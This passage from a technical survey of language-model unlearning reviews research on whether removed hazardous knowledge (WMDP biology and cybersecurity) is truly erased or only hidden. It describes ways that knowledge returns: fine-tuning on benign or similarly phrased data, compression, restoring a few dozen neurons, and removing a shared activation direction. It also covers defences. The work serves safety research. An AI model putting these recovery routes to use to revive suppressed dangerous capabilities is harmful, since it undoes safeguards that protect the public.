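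Another experiment suggests that ELM left some of the missing adjacent knowledge in the weights, along with some of the hazardous knowledge. Diamant and colleagues put a few questions with their answers before the test questions. For most models this made no difference or lowered the score to chance. But when the ELM version of Zephyr was given other boundary questions first, its boundary score rose from 28% to 93%. Harmless school and college biology questions raised its WMDP score from 26.6% to 55.8%.

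### Telling targeted removal from collapse

TRIAGE also separates adjacent knowledge from general knowledge, and it adds a measurement of the weights. For the question tests, Ataee and Triantafillou used WMDP as the forget group; MMLU's sections on virology, college biology and computer security as the adjacent group; and the rest of MMLU as the general group. For the weight measurement, they used matching collections of text, with Wikipedia as the general one.

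The internal measurement starts with the sensitivity of each weight *i* to a collection of texts *C*:

*F*ᵢ(*C*) = average over the texts in *C* of (∂*ℓ*/∂*θ*ᵢ)²

This is the squared gradient of the loss, so it is large when a small change to the weight would affect the model's predictions a lot. Listing the values for all the measured weights gives *F* for the original model and *F*′ for the edited one. The relative change is

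‖*F* − *F*′‖ / ‖*F*‖

Ataee and Triantafillou sort each edited model into one of four classes, applying these rules in order:

1. If the change is below 1.5% for all three collections, the edit made no real difference.
2. If the change for Wikipedia is above 1% and at least three quarters of the larger of the other two, the model has collapsed.
3. If the change is larger for hazardous text than for adjacent text, the removal is partly localized.
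4. Otherwise, the edit has mainly caused collateral damage.

They tested 12 methods on four models. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, including its score after brief retraining on 50 documents from the forget set. Adaptive RMU adjusts the length of RMU's target vector to suit the model. Negative preference optimization adapts direct preference optimization, a method for training chatbots.

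| Method | Class | WMDP biology | Adjacent biology | General knowledge | WMDP biology after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | none | 69.8% | 77.5% | 65.7% | not tested |
| RMU | Partly localized | 32.9% | 60.0% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Adaptive RMU | Collateral damage | 26.9% | 47.5% | 61.4% | 68.7% |
| Negative preference optimization | Collateral damage | 52.9% | 72.5% | 62.9% | 69.4% |
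| Direct preference optimization | Collateral damage | 64.1% | 72.5% | 64.1% | 69.8% |
| Gradient ascent | Collapse | 24.7% | 25.0% | 26.8% | 24.7% |

RMU and adaptive RMU, the methods that looked best before retraining, had the largest rises in score after it. Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, their scores rose by 27 and 30 percentage points, compared with 16 for negative preference optimization. This is mostly because every model that hadn't collapsed returned to about 69% in biology, so the ones that had lost the most had the most to regain. The result still counts against RMU, because its larger initial effect was no more durable. Scores in adjacent biology also recovered, reaching 77.5% in both RMU models, which suggests that the edits had mostly suppressed that knowledge rather than erased it.

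After gradient ascent, the model recovered no biology knowledge because it no longer worked. It and a model edited with gradient difference each answered 314 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions correctly, probably because both always chose the same letter.

The adjacent scores in the table are less precise than they look, since they move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies only 40 questions. Ataee and Triantafillou also report results on all 310 of MMLU's virology and college biology questions. The RMU model got 61% of these right, compared with 64% for a model that had barely changed when it was edited. The damage to biology was therefore much smaller than the fall from 77.5% to 60.0% suggests. The damage to computer security was substantial, with the RMU model scoring 58% compared with 82%.

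The fuller results also show more damage to subjects closer to the target. Adaptive RMU lowered the college biology score only from 77% to 71%, but the virology score from 53% to 31%, a difference that a single test of biology as a whole would have averaged out.

The four classes are a less reliable guide to lost knowledge. Direct preference optimization changed the model's sensitivity to adjacent text by 17.8%, more than twice the change for hazardous text, yet the score on adjacent questions fell by less than a tenth. Across the 12 methods, the internal and question-based measures of how well an edit was targeted were almost uncorrelated (−0.13). Negative preference optimization was classed as collateral damage on Qwen3-32B, although it didn't lower that model's scores on WMDP or general knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou recommend using the classes to decide which models need closer testing.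 The internal measure is most useful for spotting collapse, where it agrees well with general test scores.

The classes also apply only to a particular edit of a particular model. RMU was partly localized on two Llama models, caused collateral damage on Zephyr and made no real difference to Qwen3-32B.

Removal was much more selective for one kind of knowledge gained in an update. In a test where Llama was trained on text from a set of novels and then made to forget some of it, negative preference optimization changed the model's sensitivity to the forgotten text by 13.3% and to the remaining text by 0.03%. Ataee and Triantafillou think this is because the fine-tuning had changed only a narrow region of the model, which fits Deeb and Roger's suspicion that fine-tuning stores facts superficially. But the two sets of text also seem to share fewer important weights than virology and weapons biology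 do, which would make this an easier test.

### Nonsense and gaps in unexpected places

A model's multiple-choice score can stay high even when it can no longer write about the subject. Ataee and Triantafillou measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so a higher value means worse predictions. RMU left Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia unchanged but multiplied it by roughly 100 on adjacent text and 10,000 on hazardous text. Negative preference optimization multiplied it by about 10³⁰ on adjacent text, which adds 69 to the average loss per token. As with DETER, a loss far above that of random guessing means the model had learned to avoid the right words, yet it still answered 72.5% of the adjacent biology questions correctly. If asked to explain something in biology, it would probably produce nonsense, while its writing on other subjects would seem normal.

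Unlearning may damage knowledge far from its target. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set doesn't contain the answer. The paper's method first tries questions close to the forget set. It then uses reinforcement learning to generate prompts, rewarding those that get poor answers from the unlearned model. This can find holes that a fixed list of questions would miss, because nobody has to guess the subject in advance.

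A forget set made of step-by-step instructions might teach a model to avoid such instructions on any subject. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests this in models that handle both images and text. Its prompts combine generic phrasing from the answers in the forget set with a harmless goal. In one type, the user claims to have finished the first steps and asks for the rest. The paper reports preliminary evidence of this kind of damage. It also raises the untested possibility that unlearning pictures of weapons could make a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment.

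### Effects on refusals and other safeguards

Removing dangerous knowledge can also weaken safeguards that depend on it. A model that no longer understands a type of software flaw may fail to notice the flaw in a customer's code, or may write it into new code. Barez and colleagues call this a blind spot and argue that good safeguards may require some of the knowledge a developer wants to remove. Refusals could also suffer, since a model has to recognise a dangerous request before it can decline it. Barez and colleagues do not measure how often these failures happen.

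Most unlearning is a form of fine-tuning, which is another reason to expect weaker refusals. Atil and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning greatly shifts the internal directions associated with refusal, while leaving the places where a model stores facts largely unchanged. Unlearning could therefore disturb refusals on subjects unrelated to the forget set, as training on school mathematics did in *Unforgotten Safety*. An unlearned model might know less about weapons biology but be more willing to help with fraud. A WMDP score would not show this, so developers should repeat their refusal tests after every edit.

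### Who decides what counts as damage

All these measurements rely on a decision about which knowledge to remove and which to keep. Ataee and Triantafillou say that adjacent questions must not depend on information the developer meant to remove, and that no automatic check can guarantee this. People have to decide what belongs in each group, and they often disagree.

People can disagree about whether unlearning has damaged a model or succeeded when it removes an answer, as two questions that Diamant and colleagues used while trying out jailbreaks show. One asks which of four substances is missing from common whooping cough vaccines. The other asks how strains of the bacterium come to evade the vaccine. A vaccine researcher needs both answers, the second perhaps more than the first, because vaccines have to keep up with the strains in circulation. A biosecurity officer might keep the first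 but want the second removed, because it could also help someone who wants the bacterium to evade the vaccine.

They could agree on every fact about the bacterium and still disagree about the edit, because the officer is thinking of one rare user who could cause enormous harm and the researcher is thinking of thousands who would use the answer well. The effect of removal also depends on how easily people could find the answer elsewhere. If it is in every textbook, removing it barely affects the researcher or an attacker. The case for removal is stronger when the model would save an attacker months of reading, but removal then takes the same help away from the researcher.

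WMDP doesn't fully separate hazardous knowledge from neighbouring knowledge, because some of its proxy questions are about ordinary science. A model with a perfect score for removal would therefore have lost some ordinary scientific knowledge too.

### Restricted models that keep the knowledge

The same answer can be safe to give one person and dangerous to give another, but an edit to the weights removes it for both. Barez and colleagues therefore argue that dual-use knowledge needs access controls. Their example is detailed information about software vulnerabilities, which security professionals need but most other people should not be given.

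A developer can keep two models, one that retains the knowledge for vetted researchers and one without it for the public. The developer can then remove more from the public model, because specialists who need advanced virology can use the researchers' model. Isolation and data filtering can both produce such a pair. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so the public version avoids damage to neighbouring knowledge and abilities, but its safety depends on those safeguards working.

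Restricted access also has drawbacks. Somebody has to check applicants' identities and work, and a large university will pass more easily than a student, a small company or a laboratory in a poor country. Delays could be serious during an outbreak, when many people suddenly need the same knowledge. The full model also becomes a valuable target, since a thief or a dishonest vetted user would get everything the developer removed from the public version. After each update, the developer has to edit the public version again and test both versions, and any damage can build up over repeated edits.

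Vetting also does little to help people who need the knowledge only occasionally. A pharmacist or biology teacher with one question about a virus is unlikely to apply for access, and will have to use the damaged model.

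## Why later training brings knowledge back, and attempts to prevent it

An update can restore knowledge that a developer removed, even when the new training data contain none of it. McKinney and colleagues saw this when training edited models on Wikipedia articles restored their original biology scores. The biology knowledge must have survived the edit in the weights. Studies of ordinary forgetting, where nobody is trying to remove anything, help explain how a model can keep a fact but fail to give it as an answer.

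### Facts that survive after the answers stop

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. Many were deliberately strange, such as a metal that melts in the cold. For each fact, they trained a small set of added weights and merged it into the model before starting the next. In one version, the training data for each fact repeated a single sentence in two formats. In the other, it contained 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated sentences correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples.

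O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the probability that the model gave to a sentence stating each fact. They measured how much of the original learning remained as

(ln *p* − ln *p*₀) / (ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₀)

where *p*₀ is the probability before the model learned the fact, *p*₁ the probability just after, and *p* the probability at the end. In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated sentences got every question about a fact wrong. In the median case, 69% of the gain was still there.

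Suppose learning about the Velm clock raised the probability of "eleven" from 0.001 to 0.95. If 69% of the gain in log probability remained, the probability would be about 0.11, which is more than a hundred times its starting value but low enough that another answer could be more likely. This seems to be what happened in the experiment, because more than two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later.

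O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others, varying the type of training data at each stage. How well the model remembered the first fact depended more on the later training than on how it had learned that fact. The table shows how many questions about the first fact it still answered correctly.

| First fact | Ten later facts from repeated sentences | Ten later facts from varied examples |
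| --- | --- | --- |
| From a repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| From varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Repeating one sentence changes the weights more than training on varied examples does, which may account for part of the difference. The evidence that the facts survived is also indirect, because O'Neill and colleagues didn't try to bring the answers back. The model also got worse at general knowledge and mathematics, so some of its failures may come from broader damage.

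### Old facts that return by themselves

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) present stronger evidence in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, because the lost answers in their experiment came back. They trained a small language model on invented biographies with details such as each person's home town and employer. For each kind of detail, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, using one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. Once the model knew both groups, they trained it on new people only.

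When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model slowly forgot both groups. When the answers came only from the second half, the model still remembered most of group B, but its recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. This training data never mentioned anyone in group A, so the facts that returned must have been in the weights throughout, a pattern researchers call spurious forgetting.

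### How a shared shift hides facts

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that showed the same three stages. It represents each question as a vector

*k* = √*α* *μ* + √(1 − *α*) *e*

where *μ* is the same for every question, *e* is specific to one fact, and *α* sets how much the questions have in common. Real questions share a lot too. "The home town of" begins the same way whoever the person is.

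Training on a new fact changes how the network responds to both parts of its question. The specific parts of different questions point in almost unrelated directions, so a change to one barely affects another. But every question contains *μ*, so a change in the response to *μ* affects them all. If *h* is the internal vector from which the network reads its answer, then *h* moves for every old fact at a rate of about

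−*α* × (average error on the new facts)

where the error is the gradient of the loss with respect to *h*. The old facts therefore all move together, towards the kind of answer that the new facts have. If the new answers are spread over the whole range, the errors mostly cancel out and there is little shared movement.

Suppose a model knows how fast the clocks run in fifty small towns, and every error is under fifteen minutes. An update then teaches it about hundreds of clocks with errors of more than half an hour. Early in the update, the model starts to answer every clock question with a large number, including the one about Velm. But it may still rate "eleven", the correct answer for Velm, above all the other small numbers. Palit and colleagues found this pattern in the simple network. Even at the lowest point of the collapse, the network ranked most of group A's correct answers first among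 the answers in their half.

The network also rescales *h* to a fixed length before it reads the answer. If the part of *h* specific to a fact has length *σ*, and the shared shift has length *s* at right angles to it, the specific part makes up this fraction of the rescaled length:

*σ* / √(*s*² + *σ*²)

With *σ* = 1, the fraction is 1 when there is no shift, 0.32 when *s* is 3, and 0.10 when *s* is 10. A larger shift lowers the fraction without changing the specific part.

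At first, the network's specific predictions about the new facts are wrong. The shift masks them, which reduces the loss, so training makes the shift larger. Once the network has learned the new facts, its specific predictions are right, and masking them increases the loss. Training then shrinks the shift, which also makes the old facts accessible again. When Palit and colleagues removed the rescaling step from the network, the old facts never returned.

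The slow decline at the end happens because each new fact also moves the old vectors slightly in different directions, and these small movements add up. Reversing the shared shift can't repair that damage, so this part of the forgetting is permanent.

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting the shared shift from the scores of the original language model. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow decline remained. They then taught OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on ordinary text, either random details about invented people or the makers of real products. Its recall of general facts fell in both cases but recovered only when it was learning about the invented people. They think recall didn't recover with the products because a product's type hints at its maker, so the shared shift continues to help with the new facts and training never reverses it.

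Even with the products, most of the old facts were still in the model. For each weight matrix, Palit and colleagues removed the single direction that contributed most to the change during fine-tuning. This restored recall of most of the old facts but reduced recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. They tested only one such model, and they expect spontaneous recovery to be weaker with real data.

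The timing of a test therefore matters for a model that is always learning. If a developer checks for hazardous knowledge while an unrelated update is hiding it, the model may pass and then regain the knowledge a few hours later from more of the same data.

### The same pattern in unlearned models

Deliberate unlearning can also hide facts behind a shared shift without removing them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had undergone unlearning for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They conclude that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". According to a Chinese news report on their work, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.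 This scoring compared the answers' text instead of the letters A to D.

That result alone doesn't prove the unlearning was shallow, because the forget set for cybersecurity covers many of the answers poorly. The experiments on the models' internal activity are more convincing. Unlearning with K-FADE and another method, CUT, had shifted the activity on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing that direction raised how often the models ranked the correct answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. This closely resembles what Palit and colleagues found, although here the shift came from an attempt to remove the knowledge.

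Other methods hid the answers near the output. In models treated with gradient ascent, negative preference optimization, SimNPO or TAR, the correct answer seemed to form partway through the layers and then fall behind other answers near the last layer. TAR (tampering attack resistance) simulates attacks during unlearning to make the removal last. All four methods had strengthened a group of neurons (individual hidden units) that respond to all kinds of text. Most of the increases were between 3-fold and 50-fold, but with TAR they reached several hundredfold. Each model had about 460,000 neurons, and in some of the models, returning a few dozen to their earlier state made some correct answers the top-ranked ones again.

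Unlearning can still make recovery harder than ordinary forgetting does. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sleeping Secrets* that fine-tuning revived private facts a model had learned and then stopped producing, but far fewer after unlearning with negative preference optimization.

### Why similar sentences bring facts back

Benign relearning is the return of removed knowledge after training on data that don't contain it. Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test deliberately uses this effect. A common explanation is that the new data are about the same topic. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, seemed to confirm this, since texts closer to the removed topic restored more of the knowledge.

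Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two flaws in that comparison. BLUR trained on each dataset for one full pass, so larger datasets got more training steps. It also measured recovery only at the end, although recovery rose and fell during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best result from each run, most of the advantage of related texts disappeared. In a test on the Harry Potter novels, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

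They suspected that sentence structure mattered more than topic, and used TOFU's invented authors to separate the two. They started with a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned about all 200 authors, and made it forget ten of them. Their target was a set of questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. They then fine-tuned the model on one of two datasets:

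- **Same topic:** other questions about the ten authors, such as where they were born. Many of these texts contained the authors' names.
- **Same structure:** questions that asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

To check that the datasets differed as intended, they measured the similarity of two texts as

1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer text)

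Identical texts score 1. On average, the same-structure dataset scored 0.45 against the target questions, and the same-topic dataset scored 0.23.

With all three unlearning methods, training on the same-structure dataset restored more names than training on the same-topic dataset. When the names had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, even long training on the same-topic dataset restored none, while the same-structure dataset restored names within a few steps. SCRUB, another unlearning method, suppressed the names fastest but was also the easiest to reverse, and the same-structure dataset restored them completely.

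The cause seems to be that unlearning acted mainly on the wrong words. Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into the author's name and the standard phrasing around it, such as "The full name of the author is". They then calculated

(average loss on the phrasing) / (average loss on the name)

This ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Every example in the forget set used nearly the same phrasing, so each unlearning step made that phrasing less likely, while each name appeared in only a few examples. The model therefore learned to avoid the phrasing more than the names. Fine-tuning on similar sentences made the phrasing likely again, which also brought back the names.

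If a developer's forget set repeats the sentence "the harbour clock in Velm runs eleven minutes fast", the model may mostly learn to avoid sentences of that form, whatever the town or the number of minutes. Later training on text about station clocks in other towns could then restore the fact about Velm's clock, while training on an article about Velm's fish market might not.

Yoon and colleagues point out that a company fine-tuning models for customers can reject training data about a removed topic, but it can't easily reject every harmless dataset that uses similar sentences.

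### Varying the wording of the forget set

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy based on their explanation. They had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in the forget set in many different ways, which cut the set's similarity to the same-structure dataset from 0.45 to 0.22. Because the questions no longer shared a single pattern, gradient ascent acted about equally on the phrasing and the names. After 50 unlearning steps, training on the same-structure dataset no longer restored any names.

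The model also needed fewer steps to forget, so unlearning damaged it less. It averaged 0.31 on the authors it was supposed to remember, compared with 0.16 when the forget set was not varied. Both scores are poor, but the improvement requires only some paraphrasing.

It is less clear how much this would help with hazardous knowledge. TOFU's questions follow a rigid pattern, whereas WMDP's forget set for biology consists of research papers. On WMDP, the texts that BLUR ranked as most, moderately and least related to the topic had similarities of 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18, and such small differences can't explain much. Counting changed characters is also a crude way to compare sentence structure. Similar phrasing is clearly one reason knowledge returns, but the Wikipedia results suggest there are others.

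### An edit that 400 ordinary examples reversed

Removing much more than the hazardous knowledge doesn't necessarily make the removal last. In Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, the developer specifies only what to keep, and the method tries to remove everything else. The model writes varied text, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards equal probabilities for every token. At the same time, the model trains normally on the knowledge to keep, such as medicine. The full loss is

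*λ* × average of ln *p*(*x*) + (1 − *λ*) × average of −ln *p*(*y*)

where *x* is text the model has written, *y* is text from the retain set, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

The edit looked thorough. Llama 3.2 1B answered about half of harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks before the edit and at most 0.3% after it. The method also removed a lot of harmless ability. When it was used to keep only medicine in OLMo 2 7B, the model's score on school mathematics fell from 71.3% to 0.4%.

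Sasaki and colleagues then fine-tuned an edited model on 400 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it answered rose to about 40%. Before the edit, their four models answered 10% to 53% of jailbreak requests, so the fine-tuning undid much of the protection. They conclude that the edit suppressed the harmful abilities without erasing them, and recommend the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune again.

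This test measured how many answers were harmful, but not whether particular facts had returned. Some of the rise may have come from the model again becoming more likely to follow instructions of any kind. But 400 examples of everyday tasks can't have taught the model much about causing harm, so most of the knowledge in those answers must already have been in the model.

### Compression

Knowledge can also return without any training. Rounding the weights to 16 bits can weaken an edit, and stronger compression, which uses even fewer bits per weight so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, can cancel more of it. Unlearning tends to change each weight only slightly, because larger changes would damage the rest of the model. Many edited weights may therefore round to the same values as the original ones, making the compressed model behave more like it did before unlearning.

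### Moving the weights further from the original

If knowledge returns because the edited weights are still close to the original ones, a natural defence is to move them further away. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied this in image classifiers made to forget particular training images. After unlearning, the classifiers recognised about 50% of those images, the same as a classifier that had never trained on them. Fine-tuning on only the other training images raised this to nearly 100%, but left the classifier that had never seen the forgotten images at 50%.

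Two measurements predicted how well a model would resist. One was the straight-line distance between the original weights *θ*₀ and the unlearned weights *θ*ᵤ. The other was whether blends of the two,

(1 − *t*) *θ*₀ + *t* *θ*ᵤ, with *t* between 0 and 1,

also work well. If every blend does, nothing separates the unlearned model from the original, and further training can easily slide back. If the blends in the middle work badly, training has to cross a barrier to return. Siddiqui and colleagues used these findings to design methods that resisted relearning better than earlier ones did. Forgetting individual images is much simpler than forgetting a field of knowledge, however, and the results may not carry over to language models.

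*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a related technique that repeatedly blends the model's weights with random values like those of an untrained network. If each blend were 99% current weights, a hundred blends would reduce the original weights' share to about 37%, not counting any training in between. The blending also damages useful knowledge, which the developer then has to restore.

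*Distance Is Not Enough*, published in August 2026, found that distance in the weights alone does not predict how robust a removal will be. A simple example shows why. At several points in a language model, an activation vector passes through a matrix *A* and then a matrix *B*, which together have the effect of *BA*. Doubling every number in *A* and halving every number in *B* moves the weights a long way, but

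(½*B*)(2*A*) = *BA*

so the model behaves exactly as before and has forgotten nothing. A developer who simply rewards distance during unlearning might get changes of this kind. The weights have to move in directions that the hazardous knowledge depends on, and a single measure of total distance can't show whether they did.

### Unlearning against a simulated attack

Another approach is to simulate later training during unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with meta-learning, which here means choosing each change to a model by its effect after further training. The researchers train a copy of the model on the forget set, as an attacker would, then calculate which changes would make the copy forget again and apply those changes to the main model. This trains the main model to resist such an attack.

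On its own, this could do a lot of damage to other knowledge, so MUDMAN also masks some of the changes. Let *f*ᵢ be the gradient of the forget loss for weight *i*, and *r*ᵢ the gradient of the retain loss. MUDMAN changes a weight only if the two have the same sign. With a step of size *η*,

change in retain loss ≈ −*η* Σ *f*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

where the sum covers only the weights that MUDMAN changes. Every product in the sum is positive, so a small step can't raise the retain loss. If the forget gradient is (1, 1) and the retain gradient is (0.5, −0.5), MUDMAN changes the first weight and leaves the second alone. It also scales the forget gradients to a standard size, which Sondej and colleagues found to be necessary.

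The mask protects only knowledge represented in the retain set, and it may also keep unlearning from removing hazardous knowledge that depends on the same weights as useful knowledge.

In tests that tried to restore the removed abilities, MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%. But Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that TAR mostly hides knowledge, so a method could beat it without erasing anything. A method that trains a model against one kind of attack may also work less well against others, so a defender would need to try many attacks and optimizers before trusting the result.

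### Stopping neurons from hiding a fact

*Erase or Hide?* addresses the hiding more directly. Suppose several neurons together add 4 points to the model's score for "eleven" when someone asks about the Velm clock. Unlearning can lower the score by weakening those neurons, or by training other neurons to subtract 6 points. In the second case, the total is −2 and the model stops saying "eleven", but the original neurons still add their 4 points. A later update that happens to weaken the subtracting neurons will bring the answer back.

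The paper finds that widely used unlearning methods create many such neurons. Its method estimates how much each neuron raises or lowers the score for the removed answer, and penalizes increases in the negative contributions during unlearning. The easiest remaining way to lower the score is then to weaken the neurons that support the answer.

Models treated with this method recovered less knowledge than models treated with strong alternatives in two retraining tests. One test used some of the removed private data, and the other used ordinary instructions, which are close to what a customer's update might contain. Both tests concerned private facts, however, and a skill such as finding software flaws probably depends on many more neurons. Blocking one way of hiding knowledge may also cause training to produce another. For example, the trigger-like disturbances that Shone and Dunlap found in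 some models scramble the model's internal activity instead of subtracting from one answer's score.

### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

All these defences start with weights that contain the hazardous knowledge. Distillation avoids this by training a second model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the first, the teacher. The Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues showed that a student that starts from random weights doesn't acquire knowledge that the teacher's outputs no longer reveal.

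They turned this into a method with three steps. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method. The second step damages a copy of the unlearned model by mixing in random values:

new weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *αβ* × random weights

Here *α* sets how much of the old model to replace, and *β* sets the size of the random values. In the third step, the damaged copy learns to imitate the outputs of the undamaged unlearned model. A higher *α* gives more protection because it leaves less of the hidden knowledge in place, but this step then takes longer and uses more compute because the copy starts closer to an untrained model.

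At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation. This is the best result of any defence here because it matches the standard for erasure rather than only beating another unlearning method. Lee and colleagues achieved it when removing a language or some arithmetic from small models. The method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, a more realistic test, but they did not show that it matched retraining there.

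Distillation can remove knowledge only if the teacher's outputs don't reveal it. Suppose the unlearned teacher no longer outputs that the Velm clock runs eleven minutes fast, but still outputs that the clock shows 12:11 when the noon ferry leaves on time. The student can learn from that answer how fast the clock runs. The initial unlearning must therefore suppress the knowledge in every form that appears during distillation. Suppressing it so broadly is likely to damage related knowledge, and the student will copy that damage.

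Distillation might take more than half the computation of the original training, so no developer could repeat it every few hours. A developer who keeps the weights could distil the model once for each major version, filter the data for the smaller updates in between, and add a stored K-FADE edit after each one, though nobody has tested this combination.

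## Repeated removals in one model

A developer who keeps updating a model will rarely remove knowledge only once. New hazards come to light, and some updates teach the model things it should not have learned. In sequential unlearning, the developer carries out these removals one after another, each starting from the weights that the last one left. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, define it formally. In simplified notation, if *U* is the unlearning method and *F*ₜ is the forget set for removal *t*, then

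*θ*ₜ = *U*(*θ*ₜ₋₁, *F*ₜ)

After removal *t*, the model should lack the knowledge in every forget set so far and keep everything else.

Small losses compound with repeated removals. If each removal reduces a model's remaining usefulness by 3%, about 54% is left after twenty removals (0.97²⁰) and almost nothing after 300. The model would keep 90% after 300 removals only if each one reduced its remaining usefulness by no more than about 0.035%, which is far too little to notice in a test after a single removal.

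Real losses can also grow from one removal to the next. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a small model forget five groups of TOFU's invented authors, one after another, using negative preference optimization with a retain loss. The model's utility score, which combines several tests of what it should still know, fell from 0.524 to 0.184. The first removal lowered the score by 8%, and the fifth lowered it by 40% from its level after the fourth.

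### Why the damage builds up

As early as 2024, *MUSE* removed four batches of news articles one after another and found that models tended to become much less useful as the removals accumulated. Dou and colleagues removed ten books from Llama 3.1 but only six from Mistral-7B, because many methods had collapsed by the sixth.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, attribute the damage to three causes, one of which is overlap between requests. Suppose a developer makes a model forget how many minutes off the public clocks in twenty towns are, one town per request. Each town's number appears in only one request, but "clock" and "minutes" appear in all twenty. If every removal halves the probability of "minutes", that probability falls to about a millionth of its original value, and the model can no longer talk about time. Yoon and colleagues found a similar effect within a single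 forget set, where unlearning acted more on the standard phrasing than on the names.

Unstable training steps also contribute. Using the same algorithm for every request tends to push the weights in similar directions each time, so the side effects add up instead of cancelling out. The last cause is drift, as each removal also changes weights that have little to do with its target and moves the model further from the state in which it worked well.

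Wuerkaixi and colleagues describe another cause, which they call cascading degradation. Removing facts about the first authors in the sequence also made their model less sure of its answers about authors not yet removed. A full-strength removal is then stronger than these half-forgotten facts require, and the excess damages other knowledge. To test this, the team compared the sequence with separate removals that each started from the original model. At a similar level of forgetting, the removals in the sequence did more damage.

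*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) had earlier reported the same effect and presented it as a benefit. The model needed only one or two rounds of training to forget later passages, far fewer than it needed for the first. The paper suggests this was because the passages resembled one another.

### How a new removal can undo an old one

All the removals change the same weights, so a later one can affect an earlier one in the same way that a removal damages neighbouring knowledge. Suppose a developer has removed the error of the Velm clock and now removes the colour of the town's lighthouse. Suppose also that the model has two weights, the gradient of the loss on "eleven" is (2, 1), and the lighthouse removal changes the weights by (−0.5, 0.2). The loss then changes by about 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0.2 = −0.8, which makes "eleven" about 2.2 times as likely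 as before. If the change were (0.5, 0.2) instead, the loss would rise by about 1.2, which would suppress the fact more than the developer wanted and do some damage to related knowledge.

Training on the retain set can have the same effect, as Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*. This training is meant to repair useful knowledge, but it may also restore knowledge the developer had removed.

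Some of the evidence that removed knowledge can return after later removals comes from models that handle images. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) describes image generators that forget a training image when asked, but the image can be recovered after later removals. In *MLUBench* (2026), which tests models that handle both text and images, gradient ascent's forgetting score on the first task fell from 0.38 to 0.01 after later removals. Part of this drop may reflect model collapse instead of returning knowledge, because gradient ascent damages models so badly.

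In *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked which channels (individual outputs of a layer) in language models mattered most to the material being removed. By the last few of twenty removal requests, the channels that had mattered most at the start were only a small share of the most important ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that other channels take over the function of suppressed ones, but some of the shift could reflect the different questions in each request.

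In the 2022 privacy experiment, passages that the models had forgotten stayed forgotten throughout the sequence, which is evidence against reappearance. But the experiment measured whether models could recite the passages, and a model that can no longer recite a text may still know the facts in it.

### FIT

Xu and colleagues designed FIT to deal with all three of the causes they identified. It handles each new request in three steps.

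The first step filters out redundant text. FIT cuts the request into short chunks, computes an embedding of each, and finds its highest similarity to anything removed before. A chunk below a set threshold goes straight to unlearning. A chunk above it gets a second check, because similar wording can hide a new fact. "The harbour clock in Velm runs eleven minutes fast" closely resembles a sentence about a slow clock in another town. FIT therefore calculates

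Δ*L* = |*L*(with the chunk) − *L*(without the chunk)|

where *L* is the model's loss on the whole request. If Δ*L* is above a second threshold, the chunk still goes to unlearning. Otherwise FIT drops it. GPT-4o rated the sensitivity of the dropped text at 1.5 to 2 on a five-point scale, depending on the model.

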